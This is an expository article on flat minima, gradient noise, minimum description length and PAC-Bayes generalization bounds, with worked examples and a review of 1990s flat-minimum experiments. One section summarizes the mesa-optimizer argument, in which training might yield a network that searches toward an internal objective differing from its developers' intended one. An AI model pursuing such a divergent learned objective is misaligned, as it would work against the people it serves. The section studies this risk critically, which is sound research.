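# Flat minima, stochastic gradient noise and minimum description length

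## Background: curvature, gradient descent and description length

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function give the right outputs on a collection of examples. Many settings of the weights usually fit the examples equally well, but they differ in how much error in the weights they tolerate. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights ruins the fit, while at a flat minimum the weights can move a fair distance with little change in the outputs. Since the 1990s some researchers have argued that a flat minimum takes less information to describe than a sharp one, that a network with a short description tends to do well on examples outside its training data, and that the usual training method moves toward flat minima on its own. This argument draws on both the geometry of training and the theory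 of data compression.

### Training a network

The loss is a single number that measures how badly a network does on its training examples. For a classifier, which outputs a probability for each possible label, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average over the examples of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that gives every correct label probability 1 has a loss of zero. The examples stay fixed during training, so the loss depends only on the weights. We can picture it as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight.

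The gradient lists the slope of this landscape in every weight direction. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given slope. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of the loss on a subset of the data, called a batch (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). One pass through the dataset is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. The gradient at each step is slightly wrong because it is computed from only 100 examples, and its difference from the gradient on all the data is called the gradient noise.

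Training often adds weight decay to the gradient update, shrinking each weight by a small fixed fraction at every step. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Weight decay is a regularizer, a method meant to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Such overfitting is most worrying in the many networks that are over-parameterized, meaning they have far more weights than training examples.

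### Curvature in a two-weight bowl

Take a network with only two weights, a and b, whose loss near its minimum is

L(a, b) = ½ (100a² + b²)

The loss is lowest at a = b = 0. Moving a by 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by the same amount raises it by 0.005. The loss rises by 0.5 only when b moves a full unit, so the surface is a long, narrow valley along the b axis.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For this bowl it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In general, the valley lies at an angle to the weight axes. The Hessian's eigenvectors point along the valley's own axes, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Moving a distance t from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λt², so if one tolerates a rise of ε, the weights can move up to √(2ε/λ) in either direction.

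Sharpness means the largest eigenvalue, here 100, unless another measure is named. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, here 101. A round bowl with curvature 100 in both directions has the same sharpness as the valley but a trace of 200, and the region where its loss stays under any given tolerance has a tenth of the area of the valley's.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent on this bowl multiplies a by (1 − 100η). At η = 0.01, the weight reaches zero in one step. At η = 0.03, the factor is −2, so each step moves a to the other side of the valley and twice as far from the bottom. Gradient descent diverges when η exceeds 2/100, which is 2 divided by the sharpness. On real networks, gradient descent on the full dataset tends to raise the sharpness until it reaches 2/η. Huang and Deng describe this regime, called the edge of stability, in their review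 *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

For a network with 1.6 million weights, the Hessian has about 2.7 trillion entries, so researchers estimate its largest eigenvalue without writing the matrix down. They use the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method that needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time; the appendix of *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) describes the procedure. The trace takes even less computation to estimate, and many researchers use it instead, though *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) argues that the largest eigenvalue matters more for generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training data. Huang and Deng describe the eigenvalues measured on trained networks as a few large outliers and a broad bulk near zero. In the two-weight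 picture, the loss surface of such a network looks more like a trough than a bowl, and some weights can change along its floor with little effect on the loss.

The bowl is only an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the stage of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million weights and saved it at every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, built to curve upward in every direction, and compared the result with the real run. Starting from the earliest saved points, the approximation predicted the real fall in loss to within 10 percent for at most 0.3 percent of the run, compared with 5 to 10 percent of the run from the latest points. The quadratic approximation is therefore reasonable late in training, when questions about minima arise.

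### A rule against a list

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the numbers from 0 to 999, and each number has a label, 0 or 1, that only Alice knows. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. But suppose the label is 1 exactly when the number's digits add up to an odd number. If she and Bob have already agreed on a language that can express this rule in 60 bits, she only needs to send those 60 bits.

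Now suppose ten of the labels break the rule. Alice can still use it if she adds that a label matches the rule with probability 99 percent. Any probability distribution that both parties know yields a code in which an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label that follows the rule then takes 0.014 bits and a label that breaks it takes 6.6, so all thousand labels take about 81 bits. If the rule and its probability together take 70 bits, the whole message takes about 151.

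This is a two-part code. Alice first sends a model, then the data as encoded with that model:

total bits = bits for the model − log₂ p(labels | inputs, model)

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to prefer the model that minimizes the total length of a two-part message: a description of the model, followed by a description of the data given the model. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the general form, which is that the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of it. The length of the message's second part is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the examples and measured in bits. Ordinary training therefore minimizes the second part and ignores the length of the first.

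The number of bits needed to describe a model depends on the description language. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, stress that for a neural network one can choose any prior, meaning any probability distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data, and that this choice determines which networks have short descriptions. The problem is smaller for general-purpose programming languages, because the length of the shortest program for a task differs between any two of them by at most a constant that does not depend on the task. That constant can still be large compared with the size of a small dataset. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that whether an individual model is simple always depends on the encoding.

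A code built for the wrong distribution wastes bits, and the KL divergence measures the waste. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, a code designed for a fair coin spends 1 bit per flip, while a code designed for this coin averages 0.47. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the KL divergence from the real coin to the fair one. In general

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over x drawn from Q, of log₂ (Q(x) / P(x))

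With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For networks, P is the prior over weights and Q is a distribution over weights that perform well after training. By the bits-back argument, Alice can send Bob a draw from Q with a net message length of KL(Q‖P). Say P spreads a single weight evenly from −8 to 8. If any value in an interval of width 1 works, sending the weight takes 4 bits; if the interval has width 1/16, it takes 8. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber based their 1997 argument for flat minima on the fact that wider intervals take fewer bits.

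### Lookup and reusable algorithms

A network could fit Alice's labels by lookup or with a reusable algorithm. In lookup, the network fits training examples one by one, with weights that serve only those examples. A reusable algorithm is one computation, in shared weights, that produces the right output for many inputs, including unseen ones. If the training examples are the numbers 0 to 999, a network that computes digit sums will also label 1,000 correctly, while a network that uses lookup can get it right only by chance.

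A list grows by one bit with every example, while the digit-sum rule takes 60 bits whether it covers a thousand numbers or a million. With only forty examples the list is shorter, so the MDL principle favors the rule only once there are enough examples to make the list longer. Training also does not necessarily find the shortest solution. Shaw and colleagues constructed by hand a compact network that solved an algorithmic task and generalized well. Their measure of description length favored this network, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find such solutions.

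### The random-label puzzle

A network too small to memorize its training labels can fit them only by finding some regularity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers are large enough to memorize theirs. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one and trained with unchanged settings. Without regularizers, a small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100 percent accuracy on the random labels and 9.78 percent on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, also without regularizers, the same network reached 100 percent on its training data and 85.75 percent on test images. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet,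 which has over a million photographs and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is a little over 100,000 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

The same training procedure also fit random labels perfectly. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this rules out the argument that a network's effective capacity is modest because it could express far more functions than SGD ever reaches. Regularizers do not save the argument either. Inception scored 89.05 percent on the CIFAR-10 test with weight decay and random cropping of the images, and 89.31 percent with random cropping alone. The experiment shows, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it,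 that guarantees based only on the architecture are usually too weak to be informative. It does not imply that large networks generalize badly, since they do well with real labels.

Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculated in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a plain list of the CIFAR-10 labels takes 166,000 bits. If the labels are random, the chance that any program could save more than 21 of those bits is about one in a million. A network that fits all the labels must therefore store close to 166,000 bits about them. The small Inception network's weights take up about 53 million bits in the standard 32-bit format, which is more than enough to hold this information.

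The true labels can be compressed, but not by sending a network's weights at full precision, since a million weights take 32 million bits, about 200 times the length of the list. Blier and Ollivier instead had Alice send the labels in blocks, each encoded with a network trained on the earlier blocks, so that Bob could repeat the training himself and never needed the weights. This took 45,300 bits in total, about a quarter of the list's length, and the final network scored 93 percent on test images. Although the network had enough capacity to memorize the list, it still learned something that shortened the message.

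A shortage of weights did not force the compact solution, so something else must favor it when one exists. Flatness is one proposed cause. Zhang and colleagues pointed out early that all perfect fits of a linear model have the same curvature, so flatness cannot favor one over another. SGD started from zero instead converges to the fit with the smallest weights. This objection does not apply to deep networks, whose perfect fits vary in curvature, but small weights remain a rival explanation.

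### Why alignment researchers ask

The kind of computation a network learns matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training might produce a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and were concerned that its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. Compression is one of their reasons for expecting such networks. They argued that training is generally biased toward less complex solutions, and that one way to compress a complicated policy is to exploit general features of the task "rather than simply memorizing the correct output for each input".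 In their example, spelling out every turn of a long maze takes many bits and a general path-finding procedure takes few, so strong enough pressure toward short descriptions might produce a solver for all mazes even if training contained only one. By contrast, a table that learns each answer separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. Their argument is theoretical, without experiments, and one source of pressure they named, limited model size, is weak in a network with weights to spare. It therefore remains open whether flatness supplies the pressure instead. Even if it does, the resulting short algorithm need not be a search, since the digit-sum rule, for example, is short and involves no searching.

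### The chain of claims

The case for flatness runs through four claims.

1. **Flat minima take few bits to describe.** The interval example makes this plausible for one weight. The trouble is that rescaling the weights of some networks changes the curvature and leaves the function untouched.
2. **Networks that take few bits to describe generalize.** Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a class of models, to generalization. On the empirical side, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, used the extra bits that a block-by-block code like Blier and Ollivier's spends, compared with coding the labels by the final network, as a gauge of how much that network holds. Across their experiments on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class sibling CIFAR-100, this quantity tracked the generalization error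 with correlations above 0.9.
3. **Training finds flat minima.** This has to hold when weights are plentiful, and it has to come from SGD itself, since the loss contains no term for flatness.
4. **Flat minima hold reusable algorithms.** This does not follow from the other three. A network might do well on new photographs by comparing them with stored ones, and so generalize without having learned anything that deserves the name of an algorithm.

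## Why a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp proposed in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of its training examples. To apply this idea in training, they needed a description length in bits for each weight that gradient descent could reduce.

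A simple way to encode the weights is to round them all to the same fine grid and use a code based on a bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on zero. The number of bits for each weight is then a constant plus a term proportional to the weight's square, so minimizing the length of the whole message amounts to ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp called it "a terrible waste of bits" to encode every weight to the same precision, since a network may work just as well when some of its weights are only roughly right.

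### Noisy weights

Their remedy was to make each weight a small Gaussian cloud, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and to let training adjust both. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior for the weight, a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Alice uses a string of random bits to pick one precise value from the cloud, and sends that value at full precision, which is expensive. Bob uses the weights and the listed errors to reconstruct the correct outputs. He can then run the same training procedure as Alice, recover the cloud she drew from, and work out which random bits she used. He has received those bits as well, so they come off the bill. This is the bits-back argument at work, and for two Gaussians the KL divergence that remains to be paid is, in nats:

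KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² − s² + (μ − m)²) / 2s²

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this refund argument to Wallace in 1990.

With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s = 1, a weight whose Gaussian distribution is centered on the prior's mean takes 2.6 bits to describe if its standard deviation σ is 0.1, and 5.9 bits if σ is 0.01. Moving the center one unit away from the prior's mean adds 0.7 bits. A weight whose distribution is identical to the prior takes zero bits.

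Noise also makes the predictions worse, and this is where curvature comes in. If the loss has curvature h along a weight, noise of size σ raises the average loss by ½hσ², or ½nhσ² nats over n training examples. Adding this to the KL cost and minimizing over σ gives

σ² = 1 / (nh + 1/s²)

The more sharply the loss curves along a weight, the less noise the weight can tolerate and the more bits it takes to describe. The number of examples and the curvature determine the precision, so nobody has to choose it by hand.

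Choosing the prior is harder. Fixing it in advance risks needing a great many bits to describe the useful weights, so Hinton and van Camp fitted it to the weights during training, as a mixture of five Gaussians. They called this "a funny kind of prior" and ignored the small number of bits needed to describe it to the receiver.

They tested the method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. Its score was its squared error on 420 test molecules, divided by the error from always guessing the mean. Of five runs, the one with the lowest training objective scored 0.286. The same network scored 0.967 without noise or penalty, and 0.317 with weight decay tuned on part of the training set. A linear model with a penalty on its squared weights reached 0.291, so the hidden units were probably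 adding little, though that penalty was tuned on the test data.

A worse problem was that the solution with the shortest total description was a network that predicted the mean for every molecule, with all its weights equal apart from the output bias. It scored about 1.0. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment for the Minimum Description Length Principle", or else for their way of describing weights. To avoid it, they started training with the weight cost at a twentieth of its proper value and raised it in stages, so the good result came from a local minimum of the cost, not the global one. With 105 examples, under this code, no rule saved as many bits as it took to describe. Alice's digit-sum rule has the same problem when she has only forty labels to send.

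Hinton and van Camp could compute the description length exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later introduced a version of the method that works for most networks.

### The box of acceptable weights

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried to get the same benefit without choosing a good prior. They set a tolerable training error and counted any weights with a lower error as acceptable. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of acceptable weights.

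Such regions can have complicated shapes, so they measured a box inside the region instead. The box has the current weights at its center and its edges parallel to the weight axes. Its half-width along weight i, written Δwᵢ, says how far that weight can move in either direction. All the weights may move at once, each by up to its own half-width, and the error still has to stay tolerable. The cost to minimize is

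B = Σ −log Δwᵢ

The volume of the box is the product of its widths, so the lowest B belongs to the largest box.

For one weight, we can calculate the number of bits from the curvature h, because the half-width of the interval is √(2ε/h) for a tolerance of ε, as in the two-weight bowl. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and both parties know that the weight lies in a range of length 2. With h = 1, the half-width is 0.141, so the range holds about 7 intervals and naming one takes 2.8 bits. With h = 100, the half-width is 0.0141, so the range holds about 71 intervals and naming one takes 6.1 bits.

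The difference is 3.3 bits, which is half of log₂ 100. It doesn't depend on the tolerance or the range, as long as the interval fits inside the range. Either cutting the tolerance to a quarter or doubling the range adds one bit to each total.

B contains neither number, since constants have no effect on gradient descent. Leaving them out let Hochreiter and Schmidhuber do without a prior, but Lappalainen (1998), who developed a similar method, pointed out that their cost function "does not define a description length", which makes it hard to compare networks of different structure. It also penalizes weights of 0.5 and 500 equally if both tolerate the same error. The user must also choose the tolerable error, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1999), in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE*, conceded that there is no best way to choose it in advance.

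### Volume, trace and largest eigenvalue

With many weights, the costs add up. If the valley lies along the weight axes, each weight contributes half the logarithm of its own curvature:

bits = ½ Σ log₂ λᵢ + terms that depend only on the tolerance, the range and the number of weights

The λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. The same expression follows from the local volume, which is the volume of the region around the solution where the loss stays within the tolerance. For a quadratic bowl, that region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂…λₖ).

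Neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue, which later work usually measures, can replace this sum. Suppose networks A and B have ten weights each. A has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and nine of 0.1, while B has ten eigenvalues of 10. We send each weight, again from a range of length 2, to the precision at which its rounding error alone would raise the loss by 0.01.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
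| Largest eigenvalue | 1,000 | 10 |
| Trace | 1,000.9 | 100 |
| Bits to send the weights | 18 | 45 |

Minimum A is 100 times sharper than the other minimum by largest eigenvalue and 10 times sharper by trace, but it takes 27 fewer bits to describe. Its one steep direction takes 7.8 bits, and its nine gentle directions take 1.2 bits each.

A small trace limits the number of bits, because the average of the eigenvalues' logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of their average, but a large trace doesn't imply that many bits are needed. Halving the largest eigenvalue removes only half a bit, however large it was, whereas halving all the eigenvalues of a network with 1.6 million weights removes 800,000 bits. A trained network has a few large outliers, which dominate the trace, and a broad bulk of eigenvalues near zero, which dominates the bit count. An experiment that reports only the largest eigenvalue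 is therefore weak evidence about description length, whether that eigenvalue is large or small. The formula fails if any eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

One can also estimate the volume directly rather than from curvature. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats the negative logarithm of the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in the region as the network's information content. This quantity rose as language models trained, and regions of weights that generalized badly were smaller than regions that generalized well.

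A box fits a valley poorly when the valley runs diagonally to the weight axes, whereas an ellipsoid can turn with it. In the two-weight valley with curvatures 100 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the largest box has half-widths of 0.01 and 0.1 if the valley runs along a weight axis. If we turn the valley by 45 degrees, both half-widths are 0.01. The region of tolerable weights has the same area, but the box is a tenth as large, so the description is 3.3 bits longer. Hinton and van Camp's method has the same weakness because its noise is independent for each weight. They knew that it would overestimate the information in weights whose errors are correlated, but hoped that training with the penalty would remove the correlations.

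### Turning the box into a penalty

Finding the box by trial and error around every setting of the weights would be hopeless, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked with the sensitivity of the outputs. Write ∂oₖ/∂wᵢ for the change in output k per unit change in weight i. They imposed two conditions on the box. One is a cap on the total change in the outputs:

Σₖ (Σᵢ |∂oₖ/∂wᵢ| Δwᵢ)² ≤ τ

The absolute values cover the worst case, in which every weight moves in the harmful direction at once.

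The cap alone leaves the shape of the box open. Say a network has one output and two weights, the output's sensitivities to them are 10 and 1, and the output may change by 0.2. Half-widths of 0.019 and 0.01 use up the allowance, and so do half-widths of 0.01 and 0.1, but the area of the latter box is more than five times as large. Hence the other condition, an equal-share rule under which each weight, moved alone by its half-width, must change the outputs by the same amount:

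Δwᵢ × Sᵢ is the same for every weight, where Sᵢ = √(Σₖ (∂oₖ/∂wᵢ)²)

With a single output, this rule picks exactly the largest box that the cap allows. The more important a weight is, the tighter its tolerance. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that without the rule, the method would reduce to lowering the network's overall sensitivity, which other researchers had already tried.

Solving the two conditions together gives each half-width, and taking logarithms gives the penalty:

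B = Σᵢ log Sᵢ + (W/2) log Σₖ (Σᵢ |∂oₖ/∂wᵢ| / Sᵢ)² + constant

W is the number of weights. The constant includes the output tolerance τ, so τ drops out of the gradient. Near a good fit with squared error, the curvature along a weight is about twice the average of Sᵢ² over the training examples, so log Sᵢ is roughly half the logarithm of the curvature plus a constant. This matches the ½ log λ of the one-weight case, with the curvature measured along the weight axes.

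The remaining term is constant when there is only one output. When there are several, the 1999 paper shows that it penalizes hidden units that influence the outputs in similar ways. The paper also shows that minimizing the sum of the log Sᵢ switches units off, because the sum falls when a unit's activation shrinks, when the unit operates where its response curve is flat, or when its influence on the output weakens.

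Training then minimizes the training error plus a multiple of B, adjusting the multiplier along the way to keep the error either tolerable or falling. B is built from first derivatives, so its gradient requires second derivatives. There are W² of those for each output, but methods from Pearlmutter and from Møller compute the needed products in time proportional to W, the same order as an ordinary gradient computation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called the procedure flat minimum search. Plain gradient descent has no such term, so their experiments test whether flatness helps when the training objective rewards it, and leave open whether SGD favors flat minima without that reward.

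### Why a larger box might mean less overfitting

A short message does not by itself guarantee good predictions. In their 1994 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber begin their argument for a connection by comparing two probability distributions over weights. Let D₀ be the training set and D the entire noisy relation between inputs and outputs from which D₀ came. Training on all of D would give a distribution concentrated on weights that suit the task as a whole, while training on D₀ gives a somewhat different one. The overfitting error is the KL divergence between the two, which measures what the network has absorbed from the accidents of its sample. Within a box, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured this error as the average error on D minus the average error on D₀, up to a constant factor.

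Nobody has D, so the argument needs two assumptions. The closeness assumption is that every minimum of the training error lies near a peak of the distribution that D would give. Without it, the training set would carry no information about the task. The flatness assumption is that those peaks are not sharp, which is true if a model can fit D well without every weight being exact. If both assumptions hold, there are broad regions of low true error close to the minima that training finds, and a large box is likely to overlap one of them.

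Whether the flatness assumption holds depends on the task. Some functions might be computable only with finely tuned weights, and a search for large boxes would then steer away from them.

The argument that flat minima generalize better depends on the minima of the training loss and the true loss being close. The distance between them must also shrink little, if at all, as curvature grows, which is a substantial assumption. If sampling error shifts the minimum by the same 0.1 along one weight in both cases, the true loss rises by 0.005 with curvature 1 and by 0.5 with curvature 100. But sampling error acts like a small tilt of the loss surface, and a tilt of slope g moves the minimum by g/h, where h is the curvature. The true loss then rises by g²/(2h), which for the same tilt is smaller at the sharp minimum. In the textbook setting, where the model can represent the true probabilities exactly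 and examples far outnumber weights, g² averages about h/n for n examples. The curvature cancels, and each weight adds about 1/(2n) to the expected test loss whether its direction is flat or steep. An over-parameterized network is far from that setting, so the calculation does not refute the argument.

*Flat Minima* (1997), the journal article that made the idea famous, rebuilt the argument on a variant of the Gibbs algorithm, which draws a network at random from the prior, reweighted so that networks with low training error are exponentially more likely. Earlier methods had put the prior on weights, but the article put it on input-output functions. In a similar spirit, Maurer (2025) proved in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* that the generalization error of one network drawn by the Gibbs algorithm is, with high probability, smaller when the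 prior volume of all networks with similar or lower training error is larger. That volume includes such networks anywhere in weight space, so many narrow minima can contribute to it as well as one wide minimum. Maurer's result belongs with the PAC-Bayes bounds, which use the KL divergence from a prior to bound test error.

### The experiments of the 1990s

The cleanest of the 1994 experiments was a noisy classification task. Each input is a point in the plane, labeled by whether its horizontal coordinate is positive. The task's designers flipped 5 percent of the labels and added noise to the coordinates, so even the best possible classifier is wrong on 9.27 percent of points. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks on the same 200 points and tested them on 120,000. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one used plain gradient descent and the other used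 flat minimum search.

The plain networks were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points worse than the best possible classifier, with an average of 1.22. The flat-minimum networks were 0.00 to 0.25 points worse, with an average of 0.08. Mean squared error on the test set fell from 0.218 to 0.188. The worst flat-minimum run beat the best plain run, so lucky starting weights cannot explain the gap. Lappalainen reproduced the result in preliminary simulations with the related method.

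In the trained networks, flat minimum search left one working hidden unit, connected to the horizontal coordinate by a weight of 30 or −30, and removed the other hidden units and the vertical coordinate. This is close to the smallest network that implements the correct rule. The solution is flat because the weight is so large. A unit with such a steep response is fully on or fully off for almost every input, so changing 30 to 29 hardly matters. Under Hinton and van Camp's scheme, with a Gaussian prior of width 1 around zero, a weight of 30 would take about 650 bits for its distance from zero alone. A flat minimum need not have small weights, and a code that uses more bits for larger weights would rank this network far behind one that weight decay might produce.

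Still, the comparison favored the flat-minimum method. All ten pairs shared one training set, and the baseline was plain gradient descent, trained without weight decay or early stopping until it fit the outliers. The true rule needs only one unit, so any method that removes surplus units would have done well.

In the recurrent experiment, a network read a stream of input pairs. It had to switch on one output whenever the pair (1,0) had appeared two steps earlier, and the other as soon as (0,1) appeared. One hidden unit is enough for this, but conventionally trained networks used both of their hidden units to store the input. All 20 networks trained with flat minimum search solved the task perfectly, and strong negative connections shut down one hidden unit. The experiment gave no evidence that the smaller solution was more accurate.

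The 1997 abstract highlights a stock market test, in which networks predicted movements of the DAX, the German share index. The test compared flat minimum search with plain gradient descent, weight decay and optimal brain surgeon, a pruning method. Flat minimum search did up to 63 percent better than the best of these. The quarterly version had 24 training examples and 68 test examples, for a network with 32 connections. The monthly version had 228 and 100, and the weekly version 320 and 100. The score added up the index changes that a network had confidently predicted correctly, subtracted those it had confidently predicted wrongly, and divided by the total movement, so a few large swings could determine the result. Each version also used three confidence thresholds, and the 63 percent figure is the best case. These samples are too small to support a general claim about flatness.

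A later experiment bears more directly on reusable algorithms. In *Unsupervised coding with Lococode* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), a network with 25 hidden units had to reproduce pictures of five by five pixels, each containing a random selection of five possible horizontal bars and five possible vertical ones. After flat minimum search on 500 pictures, 15 hidden units had dropped out, and each of the remaining ten detected one bar. The network failed on one of 500 test pictures. By chance, about four in five of the test pictures would already have appeared in training, so the network failed on at most one of roughly a hundred new combinations. Plain gradient descent removed no units and left weights without visible structure. Each detector's weights are reused for every picture that contains its bar, though the task itself was built from reusable parts.

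The gain was much smaller on real data. When the same method was used to preprocess recordings of 11 vowels, the average error was 42 percent on speakers outside the training data. Simply copying the label of the most similar stored recording gave an error of 44 percent.

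## From short descriptions to generalization bounds

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had to assume that regions of low training error lie close to regions of low true error. Learning theory can connect short descriptions to good predictions without this assumption. It requires instead that the training examples be independent draws from the same source as future examples, and that Alice and Bob fix their code for networks before either of them sees the training data.

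### The price of a bit

Suppose the code gives the trained network a message of L bits, and there are n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Test error here is the probability of a mistake on a new example. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a network described in 10,000 bits has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. The gap is at most 8 points at 1,000 bits and 2.5 points at 100 bits.

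The proof starts with a single network chosen without looking at the data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, like the share of heads in n coin flips, so the chance that it understates the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks from a huge number of networks, and some of them will have a low training error by luck. We therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ among all the networks, giving a network with an L-bit message the share δ × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ if no message is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a network's share and solving for ε gives the formula.

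This is the Occam's razor bound. Langford (2005) calls it the simplest bound that uses only the training set, and proves that nobody can improve it without extra information.

The code must be chosen before training, because otherwise anyone could assign a one-bit message to the trained network. The proof doesn't use simplicity in the everyday sense. A code that gave its shortest messages to bizarre functions would yield an equally valid bound, but a useless one, since those functions would not fit the data. The theorem is therefore compatible with the remark by Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to generalization. The guarantee comes from guessing in advance, through the choice of code, which networks will fit the data.

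A bound is vacuous if it permits an error of 100 percent. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this happens when the network's description reaches about 144,000 bits, even if the training error is zero. A plain list of the labels takes 166,000 bits, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for a network that stores the list. But it gives none for an ordinary network either, unless someone finds a very short code for that network. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments has 1.6 million weights, so its code would have to use less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

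### Coding a region instead of a point

The Occam bound counts the bits that pick out one exact network. If many nearby networks do equally well, Alice doesn't care which of them Bob ends up with, and by the bits-back argument she can recover the bits that she spent on the choice. The PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester proved in 1999, makes the same saving in the bound. Let P be a distribution over networks fixed before seeing the data, and let Q be any distribution chosen afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

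average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1))

with the KL divergence in nats. If Q puts all its weight on one network, the KL divergence is the length of that network's message in nats, and we are back to the Occam bound apart from a small logarithmic term. A sharper version treats the training and test errors as the biases of two coins and bounds the KL divergence between those coins by (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1). It helps most when the training error is close to zero, because the gap then shrinks roughly in proportion to KL/n rather than to its square root.

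For neural networks, the usual choice for both distributions is a Gaussian. Let the prior have mean mᵢ for weight i and the same standard deviation s for every weight, and let Q have means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ. Adding up the formula for one weight gives

KL(Q‖P) = Σ (ln(s/σᵢ) − ½ + σᵢ²/2s²) + Σ (μᵢ − mᵢ)²/2s²

Flatness affects the first sum, which is zero when σᵢ = s and grows as σᵢ shrinks below s. A flat minimum tolerates a large σᵢ, so this sum can stay small there. The second sum is the squared distance from the center of the prior and does not depend on curvature.

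Small contributions to the KL divergence from each weight add up in a large network. With a million weights, setting every σᵢ to 0.9s adds 10,400 nats, which raises the error bound by 29 percentage points for 60,000 examples. Moving every mean a seventh of s from the prior's center adds about the same number of nats. To get a useful bound for a large network, almost every weight must tolerate noise nearly as large as the prior's and stay close to the prior's center. This is a much stronger condition than a small largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

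Flatness alone does not rank networks correctly, because distance matters too. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives a measure of this kind for noise of the same size σ in all weights, centered on zero. Apart from terms that are nearly the same for all networks, the measure is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 4σ². Suppose network A has a weight vector of length 10 and tolerates σ = 0.01, while network B has length 30 and tolerates σ = 0.02. Network B is flatter, but its measure is larger, at 562,500 compared with 250,000 for A. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) accordingly splits the PAC-Bayes bound into two factors, the loss under perturbation and the KL divergence from the prior. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), rescaling the weights without changing the function still changes bounds built on flatness.

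### Guarantees for noisy networks

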